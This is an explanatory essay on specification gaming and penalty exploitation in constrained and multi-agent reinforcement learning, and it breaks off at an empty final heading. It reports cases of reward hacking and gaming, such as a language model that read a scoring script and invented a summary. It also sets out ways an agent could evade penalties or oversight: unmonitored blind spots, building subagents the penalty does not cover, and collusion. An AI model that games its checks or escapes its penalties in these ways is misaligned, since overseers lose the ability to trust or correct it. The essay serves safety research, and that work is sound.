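# How agents exploit penalties in multi-agent systems, and whether learned costs resist it better than hand-coded ones

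## Constraints, costs and specification gaming

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, the reward, that rates the result. Over many repetitions it adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each state, to increase the total reward it can expect. Designers usually also want some things to happen rarely or never, and such a requirement is called a constraint. To include a constraint in training, they add a second number, the cost, which the system records whenever it detects a sign that the agent has broken the constraint. They then subtract the cost from the reward. An agent can learn to avoid the cost without obeying the constraint. Agents that share an environment have more ways to do this, because each can change what the others do and what the system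 records about them.

A warehouse robot might earn a point for every parcel it delivers, under the constraint that it must not hit people. A bumper records the cost by registering contacts. The true cost is the harm to people, which the designer wants to prevent whether or not the bumper registers it. The recorded cost is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designer wants, just as delivered parcels are a proxy for a well-run warehouse. The bumper rule is a hand-coded cost because a person wrote it. A learned cost comes from a model that engineers have fitted to data, demonstrations, human judgements or text.

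### Gaming and failing to learn

Specification gaming, often called reward hacking, means scoring well on the stated objective without doing what its designer intended. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) collects around 60 examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, a boat in a racing game earned points for hitting green blocks along the course, and it went in circles hitting the same blocks instead of finishing the race. Krakovna and colleagues blame the task description, not the learning algorithm, which did what it was built to do. A better algorithm may make the problem worse, because it can find loopholes that a weaker one would miss.

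*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly. A robot arm that knocks the red block off the table does not qualify, because it scores badly, and more training might fix it. One of the paper's tasks asks a language model to summarise a set of articles, one of which is an empty file. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring script, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and invented a summary of the missing article, which meets both conditions. The paper also reports that some weaker models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to game them, so a low rate of gaming can be a sign of incompetence.

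Applying the test takes some care. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested language models on small grid puzzles with a visible reward and a hidden one that tracks what the designer wanted. In a puzzle with a hazardous shortcut and a supervisor who is sometimes absent, GPT-5-mini averaged 28.09 on the visible reward and 13.39 on the hidden one. But it preferred the shortcut whether or not the supervisor was there, so the gap does not show that it had noticed the supervisor's absence. In a boat-race puzzle, the same model stepped back and forth over a single reward tile, which Çağatan and Zhao count as reward hacking. That earned it only 9.43 visible points, however, while Qwen3-235B-Thinking earned 24.07 by going round the track as intended, so the behavior looks more like a failure to find the better policy than an exploit. The prompts also withheld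 each puzzle's goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told another model, Qwen3-235B-Instruct, to complete laps, its hidden score rose from −9.06 to 21.96.

How often language-model agents game their specifications depends heavily on the test. For *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) planted optional shortcuts in three data-modelling tasks and judged 57.1% of runs to be reward hacking. Rates ranged from 20.8% to 76.1% across seven agents built on models such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which covers agents that use software tools, exploit rates ranged from 0% to 13.9%.

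The economist Charles Goodhart described the general idea in 1975, when he observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people try to use it for control. Goodhart's law is usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

### The constrained problem and its penalty form

A penalty turns a cost into a target in a precise way. Write π for a policy, R(π) for the total reward it can expect over an episode (one run of the task from start to finish), and C(π) for the total cost it can expect. The designer chooses a cost limit d. The standard problem, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, set it out, is then:

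maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

Both totals usually discount the future by multiplying an amount t steps away by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. The limit applies to an average over episodes. If d = 0.1 and each contact has a cost of 1, then, ignoring discounting, the warehouse robot can hit someone in one episode out of ten and still satisfy the constraint. Designers who cannot accept that need a stricter condition that holds at every step. Such conditions are hard to learn, and engineers often enforce them with an external filter that overrides unsafe actions.

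Learning algorithms cope more easily with one number than with a number and a limit. A common method therefore folds the cost into the reward:

maximise R(π) − λ × C(π)

Here λ is the penalty weight, or Lagrange multiplier. At each step the agent receives its reward minus λ times its cost, and Kushwaha and colleagues describe λ as the price of violating the constraint. Nobody knows the right price beforehand, so the algorithm searches for it. After each round of training it compares the cost with the limit and updates the weight:

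new λ = λ + η × (C(π) − d), or zero if that comes out negative

Here η is a small step size. The weight rises while the cost exceeds d and falls when the cost is below d.

Suppose a short cut past the packing bench lets the warehouse robot deliver three more parcels per episode but causes 0.5 contacts on average, and that the robot never touches anyone otherwise. At a fixed weight of 2, the robot gains 3 points and loses 1 to the penalty, so it takes the short cut. If contacts are instead limited to an average of 0.1 per episode, the short cut exceeds the limit and the weight rises. Once the weight passes 6, the penalty is larger than the gain, so the robot stops taking the short cut and the weight starts to fall. The best policy within the limit is to take the short cut in one episode out of five, which averages exactly 0.1 contacts. This is why, as Kushwaha and colleagues explain, the optimal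 policy under a constraint may have to choose partly at random. They also warn that the weight is hard to tune. If it is too small, the agent breaks the constraint while it learns, and if it starts too large, the agent learns slowly.

These formulas don't include the true cost. If the robot finds a way past the bench in which it brushes people with a side that has no bumper, the recorded cost falls below the limit and the weight stops rising.

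### Several agents

With several agents, the same problem becomes a constrained Markov game, in which agents share an environment and seek reward while keeping expected cost under a limit. Their combined actions determine what happens next. Designers can attach the cost to each agent or to the group.

Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, attach it to each agent. The agents share one reward, but agent i has its own cost Cᵢ and its own limit dᵢ, and π now stands for the policies of all agents together:

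maximise R(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every agent i

In Gu and colleagues' version, an agent's cost at any moment depends on the state of the environment and on that agent's own action. Other agents' actions affect it only later, by changing the state. For example, they describe a car that crosses on a red light. The other cars may be in no immediate danger of hitting pedestrians, but the resulting traffic soon creates hazards. They also point out that actions that are safe individually can be dangerous together, as when two cars enter an unprotected junction and neither driver is aware of the other.

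Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, use a single shared cost C with a single limit d. The penalty form keeps its shape, with one weight for the whole team:

maximise R(π) − λ × (C(π) − d)

Because d is a constant, subtracting it changes nothing for the agents, but it makes the update rule for λ easier to see. A shared cost suits harms that can't be attributed to any one agent. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, three robots carry a large load towards an obstacle. If the load hits the obstacle, the cost measures how badly the team did, but not whose push was to blame. When the training method assigns blame equally, the robots make conflicting corrections and get stuck, when one should push sideways while the other two keep going. Zheng and colleagues instead divide each increase in the cost among the robots according to how strongly each one's action influenced the violation,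 and they still use the undivided cost to update λ. In the carrying task, their teams finished safely between 1.6 and 5.1 times as often as teams trained with other constrained methods.

A separate cost for each agent assigns responsibility to a particular agent, but it can miss a danger that arises only from the agents' combined behavior. A shared cost catches that danger but makes responsibility harder to assign. Agents may also have separate or opposed rewards, in which case there is no single best joint policy. Researchers then look for an equilibrium, a set of policies that respects the constraints and from which no agent gains by changing its policy alone. Agents can also collude, which means gaining jointly by undermining a rule or harming a third party, with or without an explicit agreement.

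### A cleaning robot that hides the dirt

A small experiment with a single agent illustrates constraints, costs and specification gaming together. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) places a simulated robot in a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and one bin. The robot has 40 steps, and at each step it can move, vacuum, or lay a rug over the dirt beneath it. The vacuum picks up one unit of dirt, which the robot must carry to the bin before it can pick up another. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts the cells that do not look dirty, including those where a rug covers the dirt. The true reward is one point for each unit of dirt that reaches the bin.

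Before training anything, Osei ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts. A policy that hid all the dirt scored 24 on the sensor and 0 in true reward. An honest policy averaged 23.9 on the sensor and 3.6 in true reward. The sensor readings are almost the same, so an agent that sees only the sensor has no reason to make the long trip to the bin instead of hiding the dirt under a rug.

The baseline agent, a small neural network, then trained for 500 episodes on the proxy. It also received small extra rewards for moving closer to dirt or to the bin. Rewards of this kind sent the racing boat round in circles, but Osei used a form that provably leaves the best policy unchanged. The trained robot ended with a proxy reward of 23 and a true reward of 0, having covered two patches of dirt and delivered none. A robot that never moved would score 20 out of a possible 24 on the proxy, because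 20 cells count as clean at the start. The trained robot beat that score without achieving anything the designer wanted, which is specification gaming on a small scale.

For the second agent, Osei added a cost of 1 whenever the robot covers dirt, and another 1 if it is still holding dirt when the episode ends. The penalty weight stayed at 2, so the rule for raising it was never used. This agent also reached a proxy reward of 23, but with a true reward of 2 and no rugs. It could have earned 4. The shortfall is mostly a failure to learn. Osei attributes it to the robot dithering near the edges of the grid.

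Listing what can happen to a unit of dirt over an episode shows an unusual property of the cost in this experiment. "Proxy" means the change in the sensor count since the start.

| What the robot does with the dirt | Proxy | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delivers it to the bin | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Picks it up and still holds it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leaves it alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

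In every row the proxy equals the true reward plus the cost. Adding up the rows for all four units gives the identity

proxy = true + cost

Osei reports 2 = 0 + 2 for the baseline and 3 = 2 + 1 for the penalised agent. The baseline figures are slightly inconsistent, since 20 clean cells plus a gain of 2 makes 22, not 23. The penalised robot laid no rugs, so its cost of 1 must mean that it finished with a unit of dirt in its hold, although the paper describes its policy as free of such abandonment.

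The penalty works because the proxy equals the true reward plus the cost, so the penalised objective, proxy − λ × cost, equals true − (λ − 1) × cost. At a weight of 1 the agent maximises the true reward, and at a weight of 2 it maximises the true reward minus an extra penalty for cheating. This holds for undiscounted totals. The agent learned with a discount factor of 0.95, under which a penalty of 2 that lies 14 steps away weighs slightly less than the one point for picking up dirt now, so training discouraged abandonment less than the formula suggests. The identity also guarantees that if some mechanism stops the cost from exceeding a cap K, the true reward is at least the proxy minus K in every episode. Osei proves this but did not train an agent under such a cap.

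The comparison between the two agents is weaker evidence than the algebra. The penalised agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of every training batch came from 20 recorded demonstrations of honest cleaning. Osei describes using demonstrations only for that agent. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations in the agent's memory, and the true reward fell back towards the baseline with the penalty still in place, so the penalty alone was evidently not enough to teach delivery. Both agents also trained and ran on one fixed layout, and the paper is a preprint by a single author.

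The identity holds because the designer knew every exploit in advance. There were two ways to raise the proxy without cleaning, and the cost had one term for each. The cost also used information the sensor lacked, whether the robot had used a rug and whether it was still holding dirt, so the designer had in effect rebuilt the true reward. Suppose the robot could also push dirt under the bin, where the sensor could not detect it. That would add 1 to the proxy and 0 to both the true reward and the cost, so the identity would fail and the penalised agent would have an unpenalised substitute for the rug.

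## Why penalties can be exploited, and what other agents add

The penalty in the cleaning gridworld worked because the designer had penalised every possible exploit. In larger environments nobody can list every exploit, so designers need to know how good a proxy must be for an agent to maximise it safely. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal answer, which is discouraging.

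### When a proxy is hackable

They call a proxy and a true objective hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. Write J(π) for the total that a policy π can expect under an objective. The pair is hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π)

A proxy and a true objective are an unhackable pair if switching to a policy that scores higher on the proxy never makes the true result worse. For a penalty, the proxy is the reward minus λ times the recorded cost, and the true objective is the reward minus λ times the true cost.

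Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy reward gives the robot a point each for the attic and bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, the proxy and true rewards are an unhackable pair. Any choice of rooms that scores higher on the proxy gains at least one room that counts and loses at most the kitchen. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the pair is hackable, because the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. The rooms' exact values can matter too. A proxy of one point per room is unhackable if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the pair is hackable, because the proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom together above the kitchen alone.

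Leaving the kitchen out of the proxy is safe only if the robot must clean each room either every day or never. Suppose it can also clean a room on only some days. Cleaning the kitchen every day and the attic on half of all days averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 in true value. Cleaning only the attic, on 60% of days, averages 0.6 on both. Switching from the first routine to the second therefore raises the proxy by 0.1 but lowers the true value by 0.9.

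Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in general. On the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, two objectives can be unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. The proof treats a policy's expected total reward as a sum over every action in every state, where each term is the reward for that action multiplied by the expected number of times the policy takes it there. Each policy is then a point whose coordinates are those expected counts, and each objective is a slope over the space of points, with a fixed uphill direction. If the two uphill directions differ, some small step goes up one slope and down the other, and an agent that can adjust its probabilities freely can take that step. Considering only policies that score nearly as well as possible, or only policies that are nearly deterministic, doesn't help, because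 each of these sets still leaves room for small steps in every direction.

The result is different for a finite list of policies, such as all the deterministic ones in a small environment. Skalse and colleagues show that any true objective then has an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects this theorem slightly by requiring that the points representing the policies not all lie on one line. However, the proof starts from the true objective, which a designer who needs a proxy usually cannot write down. Restricting an agent to deterministic policies can also rule out the best policy within a cost limit. The warehouse robot's best policy within its limit, for example, was to take the short cut at random in one episode out of five.

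None of this gives the probability that a trained agent will find a harmful change. Skalse and colleagues warn that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking", and they concede that their definition may be too strict because it treats both directions of disagreement alike. A proxy and a true reward count as hackable even if they conflict only over a policy with a low proxy score and a high true one. Their example is a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes, which would not be a concern. For frequencies, they cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, in which training on hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) makes the definition less demanding by applying it to only two policies, a fixed reference policy and the best policy under the current learned reward. Under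 the paper's assumptions, the pair of objectives is then unhackable.

The theorem applies whether a person wrote the proxy or a model learned it, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. If learned costs resist exploitation better than hand-coded ones, it must be because agents find the errors in learned costs less often or because those errors do less damage.

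### Fines, averages and blind spots

The simplest way to exploit a penalty is to pay it. Suppose that breaking a constraint brings a gain g, that the system detects the violation with probability p, and that the penalty is F. An agent that maximises its expected reward will break the constraint whenever

g > p × F

If the warehouse robot gains 3 points from a violation and the penalty is 5, the penalty deters it when detection is certain. If the bumper registers only half of all contacts, the expected penalty falls to 2.5 and the robot still gains by committing the violation. The designer could restore deterrence by raising the penalty above 6. An automatically adjusted penalty weight would also rise, but only until the recorded cost met its limit. If that limit were 0.1 recorded contacts per episode, the robot would still hit people 0.2 times per episode, because half the contacts go unrecorded.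 Similarly, for a penalty to deter language-model agents that check each other's work, the penalty multiplied by the probability of detection must exceed the gain from a violation.

People do not always respond to a penalty as the inequality predicts. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, over 20 weeks in 1998. The centres closed at four in the afternoon, and when parents came late a teacher had to stay with the children. For the first four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centres, chosen at random, then announced a fine of 10 shekels per child, about $2.70, for parents who came ten minutes late or more. The other four centres served as a control group. At the start of week 17 the six centres dropped the fine without explanation. Averaging the figures for the individual centres gives the following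 numbers of late arrivals per centre per week:

| | Weeks 1–4, before the fine | Weeks 5–16, during the fine | Weeks 17–20, after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four control centres | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Detection was certain, so p was 1, and a parent who valued the extra time at more than 10 shekels had reason to come late and pay. But lateness had been free before, so this does not explain why late arrivals doubled. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say they cannot tell from their data which is right. One is that the contract did not mention lateness, so parents feared some unspecified consequence, such as losing their place, until the fine showed them the worst that was likely to happen. The other is that parents had seen the teacher's extra time as a kindness they shouldn't abuse, and after the fine they saw it as a service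 they could buy. Gneezy and Rustichini expect that a large enough fine would have reduced lateness.

Later evidence is mixed. In a second field study with ten centres, Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, again found that a 10-shekel fine increased lateness, most of all among families that had often been late before. In a survey, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020), in *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, found that fines deterred people and that their answers returned to the baseline once the fines ended. They caution that a survey is not a field experiment. Only part of the day-care result applies to an agent that maximises a numerical reward. Such an agent will accept a penalty smaller than its gain, but it has no sense of obligation for a fine to replace, so adding a penalty to an action cannot make that action more attractive to it if nothing else in its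 environment changes.

An agent can also exploit a limit on average cost. Suppose each contact has a cost of 1 and the limit is an average of 1 per episode. An agent that makes ten contacts in one episode out of ten and none in the other nine meets the limit, as does an agent that makes one contact in every episode. Treating them as equal is reasonable if ten contacts in one episode are exactly ten times as bad as one. But if one contact is a nudge and ten are a serious injury, the first agent does more harm, and an agent that gains more from rare, large violations will choose them. For this reason, *Quantile Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proposes limiting the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold, rather than the average cost.

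That condition has the form

P(C > ℓ) ≤ ε

where C now stands for the cost of a single episode, ℓ is the threshold and ε is the tolerated share of bad episodes. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that an ordinary constrained method can in principle enforce it, by replacing the cost with a signal that equals 1 if the episode exceeds the threshold and 0 if it does not. With ℓ = 1 and ε = 0.05, the agent that has a cost of 10 in one episode out of ten fails. With ε = 0.1 it passes, and it would also pass if its bad episodes cost 1,000 each, because the condition ignores how far a cost exceeds the threshold.

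Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, a measure that investors also use, takes the size into account. It is the average cost over the worst share ε of episodes:

CVaR = the smallest value, over all choices of η, of η + (1/ε) × E[max(C − η, 0)]

Here E means the expected value. In the example, the CVaR is 10 for the worst tenth of episodes and 5 for the worst fifth, because half of the episodes in that fifth have zero cost. Both values exceed a limit of 1. Kushwaha and colleagues recommend CVaR for rare events with serious consequences. *Efficient Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trust Region Conditional Value at Risk* (2023) reports that two earlier methods with CVaR limits produced fewer violations than methods with limits on expected cost.

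All of these limits use the recorded cost, so none of them restrains an agent that does the same harm where nobody measures it, such as on the side of the warehouse robot that has no bumper. The short cut past the packing bench gained that robot 3 points and caused 0.5 recorded contacts per episode. Suppose a path along the wall gains 2.5 points and causes as many contacts, all on the side without a bumper. With a penalty weight of λ, the short cut is worth 3 − 0.5λ, while the wall path is worth 2.5 at any weight. Once λ exceeds 1, the robot prefers the wall path. It hits people as often as before, but its recorded cost is zero in both its average episode and its worst. Raising the weight further doesn't reduce these contacts, because it lowers only the value of the short cut.

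In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2019) calls such a path the "nearest unblocked strategy", a term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The damage can be large. Skalse and colleagues cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's proof that optimising a proxy which omits some relevant features can drive the true reward arbitrarily low. The proof assumes decreasing marginal utility and increasing opportunity cost, so it does not cover every environment.

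### What other agents add

To any one agent, the other agents are part of the environment. As long as their policies stay fixed, it faces a single-agent problem and can exploit a penalty in all the ways described so far. When the others learn too, the gain from a violation can change. Gneezy and Rustichini point out that if punishment drives some criminals out of business, crime may become more profitable for the rest. Similarly, a penalty that keeps most warehouse robots off a short cut makes it less crowded and therefore faster, so the remaining robots may gain more from using it than they lose to the penalty.

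An agent that plans ahead must also predict what the other agents will do, and it can go wrong even with a perfect reward if its predictions are inaccurate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that when an agent has a wide enough range of policies and plans with an inaccurate model of its environment, there is almost always some change of policy that looks better in the model but is worse in reality. Restricting the agent to a finite set of policies does not guarantee that a safe but imperfect model exists, though it does guarantee this for rewards.

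Manheim sorts failures between agents into five modes. He defines a multi-agent failure as one in which an agent that could do well in some circumstances damages its own outcome because of what other agents do, even if no one intends harm. The definition concerns the agent's goal, not a designer's constraint, but the two coincide if the designer wants the agent to pursue that goal.

Accidental steering, the first of his modes, occurs when the combined actions of several agents push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. In one of Manheim's models, each agent i chooses an amount xᵢ, and its metric Mᵢ is simply that amount. Its real goal Gᵢ depends on the total:

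Mᵢ = xᵢ

Gᵢ = a + (sum of all x) if the sum is at most T, and a − (sum of all x) if it is more

Here a is a constant and T is a threshold at which the system breaks. Manheim gives no numbers, so these are illustrative. Five factories discharge waste into a river that can absorb 3 units a day, and each factory has its own limit of 1 unit. If each emits 0.6, the total is 3.0 and the goal equals a + 3. If each emits 0.9, every factory's metric rises by half and none exceeds its own limit, but the total reaches 4.5 and the goal falls to a − 4.5. A cost that records breaches of the individual limits is zero in both cases.

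This counts as specification gaming because every agent scores well but the result is bad, even though no agent was looking for a loophole. A limit of 0.6 per factory would protect the river from five factories but not from six. Manheim's own example is overfishing, where fleets in separate regions each see only their local stock until the whole population collapses. He also mentions two simple pricing programs on Amazon that kept reacting to each other's prices until an ordinary biology book cost tens of millions of dollars.

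Coordination failure means that agents with compatible goals get in each other's way. In Manheim's model, agents bid for shares of a fixed resource and then spend what they have left on using it. Suppose two agents have 10 units of money each. If both bid 1, each gets half the resource and has 9 left to use it. If both bid 5, each still gets half but has only 5 left. Manheim compares this higher bidding with scientists who spend research time on grant applications. The higher bidding is wasteful, but it isn't specification gaming unless the agents' scores reward them for winning the bids.

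The other three modes involve an opponent and a victim. In adversarial optimisation, the opponent knows how the victim makes decisions and steers it into situations that it handles badly. Manheim describes how the energy company Enron could legally profit from strategically timed maintenance, because the electricity market set prices by a known optimisation rule. An opponent can also exploit a victim's penalties. At a junction, a robot that knows its rival must avoid contact could drive straight at it and count on the rival to give way. The robot would then get through first because of a rule meant to protect people.

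Input spoofing and filtering corrupt what the victim observes. An opponent can manufacture evidence, such as false reviews on a rating system, or hide true evidence, as financial traders do when they make deals on private exchanges. A learned cost is especially vulnerable to these attacks if the model behind it keeps learning from data the agents produce. Goal co-option needs more access, because the opponent must control the computer system on which the victim runs or depends. The opponent then changes the victim's reward function, outputs or training labels. Manheim cites a "label flipping" attack that made a classifier worse by changing a limited number of its training labels.

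Manheim supports this list with toy models and examples, not experiments, and in 2019 he judged the failures seen so far to be "minimally disruptive". He also doubts that the usual remedies work in multi-agent systems. An agent that settles for a good result instead of the best one is less likely to exploit others or accidentally push a system too far, but agents that still pursue the best result can exploit it. His examples mostly involve two parties, or several agents that do no harm individually. He leaves out groups that coordinate to manipulate a system, which matters for collusion, for instance among pricing agents that interact repeatedly.

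### Who pays for a shared cost

A shared cost would protect the river because it can respond to the total, but it can also weaken the penalty for each agent. Suppose ten robots share a warehouse with a penalty weight of 2, and each can gain 0.5 points from a violation with a cost of 1. A robot that bears its own cost loses 2 points, so it has no reason to break the rule. If the designers instead average the cost over the team and penalize every robot for the average, a robot that breaks the rule alone loses 2 × 1/10 = 0.2 points and comes out 0.3 ahead, while the other nine lose 1.8 between them. If all ten break the rule for this reason, each gains 0.5 and loses 2, ending up 1.5 points worse off than if nobody had broken it.

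An adjustable weight can partly correct this, because once it exceeds 5, the penalty for a violation is larger than the gain of 0.5 even after division by ten. But averaging over agents can hide one agent's violations, just as averaging over episodes can hide a disaster. If the limit on the team average is 0.1, one robot can have a cost of 1 in every episode while the other nine have none, and the weight never rises because the average meets the limit. Gu and colleagues avoid this by giving each agent its own limit, which the offending robot would exceed tenfold.

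Dilution requires a private gain and a shared cost. Zheng and colleagues study teams in which all agents share both the reward and the cost. In such a team, the robot's violation adds 0.5 to the reward and 2 to the penalty, so no member has a reason to break the rule. Averaging both amounts across the team gives 0.05 and 0.2, so the penalty still outweighs the reward. But the designers must treat both amounts the same way. If they gave each robot the team's total reward but only a tenth of the penalty, each would gain 0.5 and lose 0.2 from the violation, and would again have a reason to break the rule.

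The cost can also be divided unequally. *Who Bears the Burden?* (2026) observes that existing methods for shared constraints enforce the cost without addressing which agents should bear it. Its method, LiRA, leaves the shared cost unchanged and learns to divide the penalty among the agents to improve their overall welfare, while they are still adapting to the division. This resembles an older idea from game theory, in which each agent has its own weight on a common constraint and the ratios between the weights are fixed in advance. However, LiRA is meant to distribute the burden better, not to resist exploitation.

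### Building an agent that the penalty does not cover

So far the number of agents has been fixed. In *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong describes how an agent could escape an impact penalty by building another agent. An impact penalty is meant to stop an agent from changing the world too much in pursuit of its goal.

One such penalty is attainable utility preservation, which Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), which builds on it, gives the reasoning: an action that greatly changes an agent's ability to achieve many unrelated goals probably has a large effect on what people care about too. For an action a in a state s, the penalty is

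penalty(s, a) = sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where ∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total that the agent could expect on an auxiliary goal i if it took action a and then pursued that goal as well as it could. An agent that suddenly becomes able to achieve many more goals has gained power, and the penalty is large.

In Armstrong's example, a robot on a grid earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. The only auxiliary goal is to reach a red button, and in one version the penalty applies whenever the robot is better placed to reach it than at the start. The robot starts eight moves from the red button, so with a discount factor of 0.9, chosen here for illustration, its initial ability to reach that button is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The short route to the blue button passes right beside the red one, where that ability would be 0.9, so the penalty there is about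 0.47. If the penalty weight is high, the robot takes a long detour.

The robot can use spare parts nearby to build a second robot and program it to walk to the blue button by the short route. The penalty measures how quickly the first robot could reach the red button. The first robot has not moved, so it collects the reward without a penalty.

For this to work, the first robot has to give up control of the second. If the second robot would obey an order to turn towards the red button, the first robot's own ability would rise and the penalty would apply. The second robot also must not press the red button, since the first robot could then achieve the auxiliary goal by waiting. As Armstrong puts it, the penalty on having the power to do something turns into a weaker penalty on doing it.

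The restriction disappears completely under the formula above, which compares each action with one step of doing nothing. Once the second robot exists, the first does nothing forever, so the formula's two terms are identical and the penalty is zero whatever the second robot does. The first robot risks a penalty only while building the second. It avoids this by programming the second robot to stand still for its first two turns, so that the first robot's path to the red button never gets longer or shorter.

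Not every impact penalty fails in this way. Armstrong finds that penalties for *losing* abilities survive, because a robot that gives its only legs to an independent second robot can no longer reach the red button itself. He also notes that an agent can get the same result without a second robot by restricting its own future actions, for instance by disabling its ability to turn while it walks down the corridor. He worked this out by hand in toy worlds rather than by testing a trained agent. In a realistic setting with many auxiliary goals, the agent would have to keep all of them balanced at once, which Armstrong expects a sufficiently intelligent agent could do.

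One reply is to base the penalty on the agent's ability to achieve its own goal instead of auxiliary ones. To keep that penalty at zero, the second robot would have to stop the first from becoming any better at achieving its goal, which seems to remove the reason for building it. But the first robot can arrange for finishing the second robot now, with a turn's delay afterwards, to be worth exactly as much as pausing now and finishing it a turn later. The penalty compares those two options, so it is zero, and the first robot does nothing after that.

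Another reply is that a powerful new agent with a single aim might reduce the first agent's prospects on all the auxiliary goals, so the penalty would be large. This reply fails if the new agent is programmed to compensate. In the comments on Armstrong's essay, one reader compares the problem to deciding whether parents are responsible for a vase their son broke, and suggests that a robust measure will need detailed knowledge of its environment. Another calls responsibility a distraction and argues that simple measures already work in complex environments.

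More recent proposals put conditions on the new agents themselves. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adopts the requirement that any agent an AI system builds must also obey shutdown commands, and combines this with an extended version of attainable utility preservation. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) modifies an agent's goal to penalize creating agents that resist correction, and the condition passes on to whatever those agents create. Its analysis assumes that the set of actions that produce such agents is known.

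Armstrong's essay raises a difficulty for that assumption. The second robot needs no intelligence, since it only has to move in a straight line, and a rolling boulder might do as well. A rule about new agents would have to cover the boulder, or the first robot could use one instead. A penalty tied to the state of the world applies whatever caused the change, so it does not depend on what counts as an agent. In a constrained Markov game, this favours a cost on the outcome over a cost on each agent's own actions.

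## Hand-coded penalties in simulated traffic and a simulated factory

A penalty on the outcome helps only if it measures the right outcome. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained automated cars in a simulated motorway merge. The cars were rewarded for the mean speed of the traffic, a seemingly reasonable measure of traffic flow, and learned to block the slip road.

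### Why stopping raises the mean speed

In the simulation, cars join a motorway from a slip road. Most of them follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard approximation of human driving in which cars go as fast as they can and brake when they get too close to the car in front. A learned policy sets the acceleration of the few automated cars, based on the position and speed of each one and of the cars directly ahead of and behind it. The human-like drivers never learn, which makes this a single-agent problem. But their speeds count towards the reward, so the policy can raise its score by changing how they drive.

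The true objective is a short commute with little acceleration. The proxy that went wrong replaces commuting time with the mean speed of all cars. Both measures can be written as penalties, one on time spent travelling and the other on driving slowly, and in ordinary traffic reducing one usually reduces the other.

They come apart when one car can speed up many others by standing still. The following numbers are illustrative. Nine cars are on the motorway and one automated car is on the slip road, all with 1,500 metres to go. If the automated car merges, the others brake to make room and all ten drive at 25 metres per second. The mean speed is 25, and each car needs 60 seconds. If the automated car stops instead, the other nine continue at 30 metres per second:

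mean speed = (9 × 30 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 27

The proxy, mean speed, rises from 25 to 27. The nine cars now need 50 seconds each, but if the tenth waits ten minutes before merging and then drives for 60 seconds, the mean commuting time rises from 60 seconds to (9 × 50 + 660) / 10 = 111 seconds. If the tenth car never merges, the mean commuting time grows without limit while the mean speed of the ten cars stays at 27.

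Stopping scores better than merging when the share of cars held back is smaller than the fraction of their speed the others would lose by letting them in. Here the policy holds back 10% of the cars, and merging would slow the others by 5/30, or 17%. If two cars out of eleven had to wait, the share would be 18% and merging would score slightly better. The exploit therefore depends on the motorway being much busier than the slip road, as it is in Pan and colleagues' simulation.

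A designer who noticed the blocked slip road might add a penalty for standing still, but a car could avoid the penalty by crawling along the road at 1 metre per second. It would take 25 minutes to cover the 1,500 metres, and the mean speed would rise to 27.1.

### Larger networks and sudden changes

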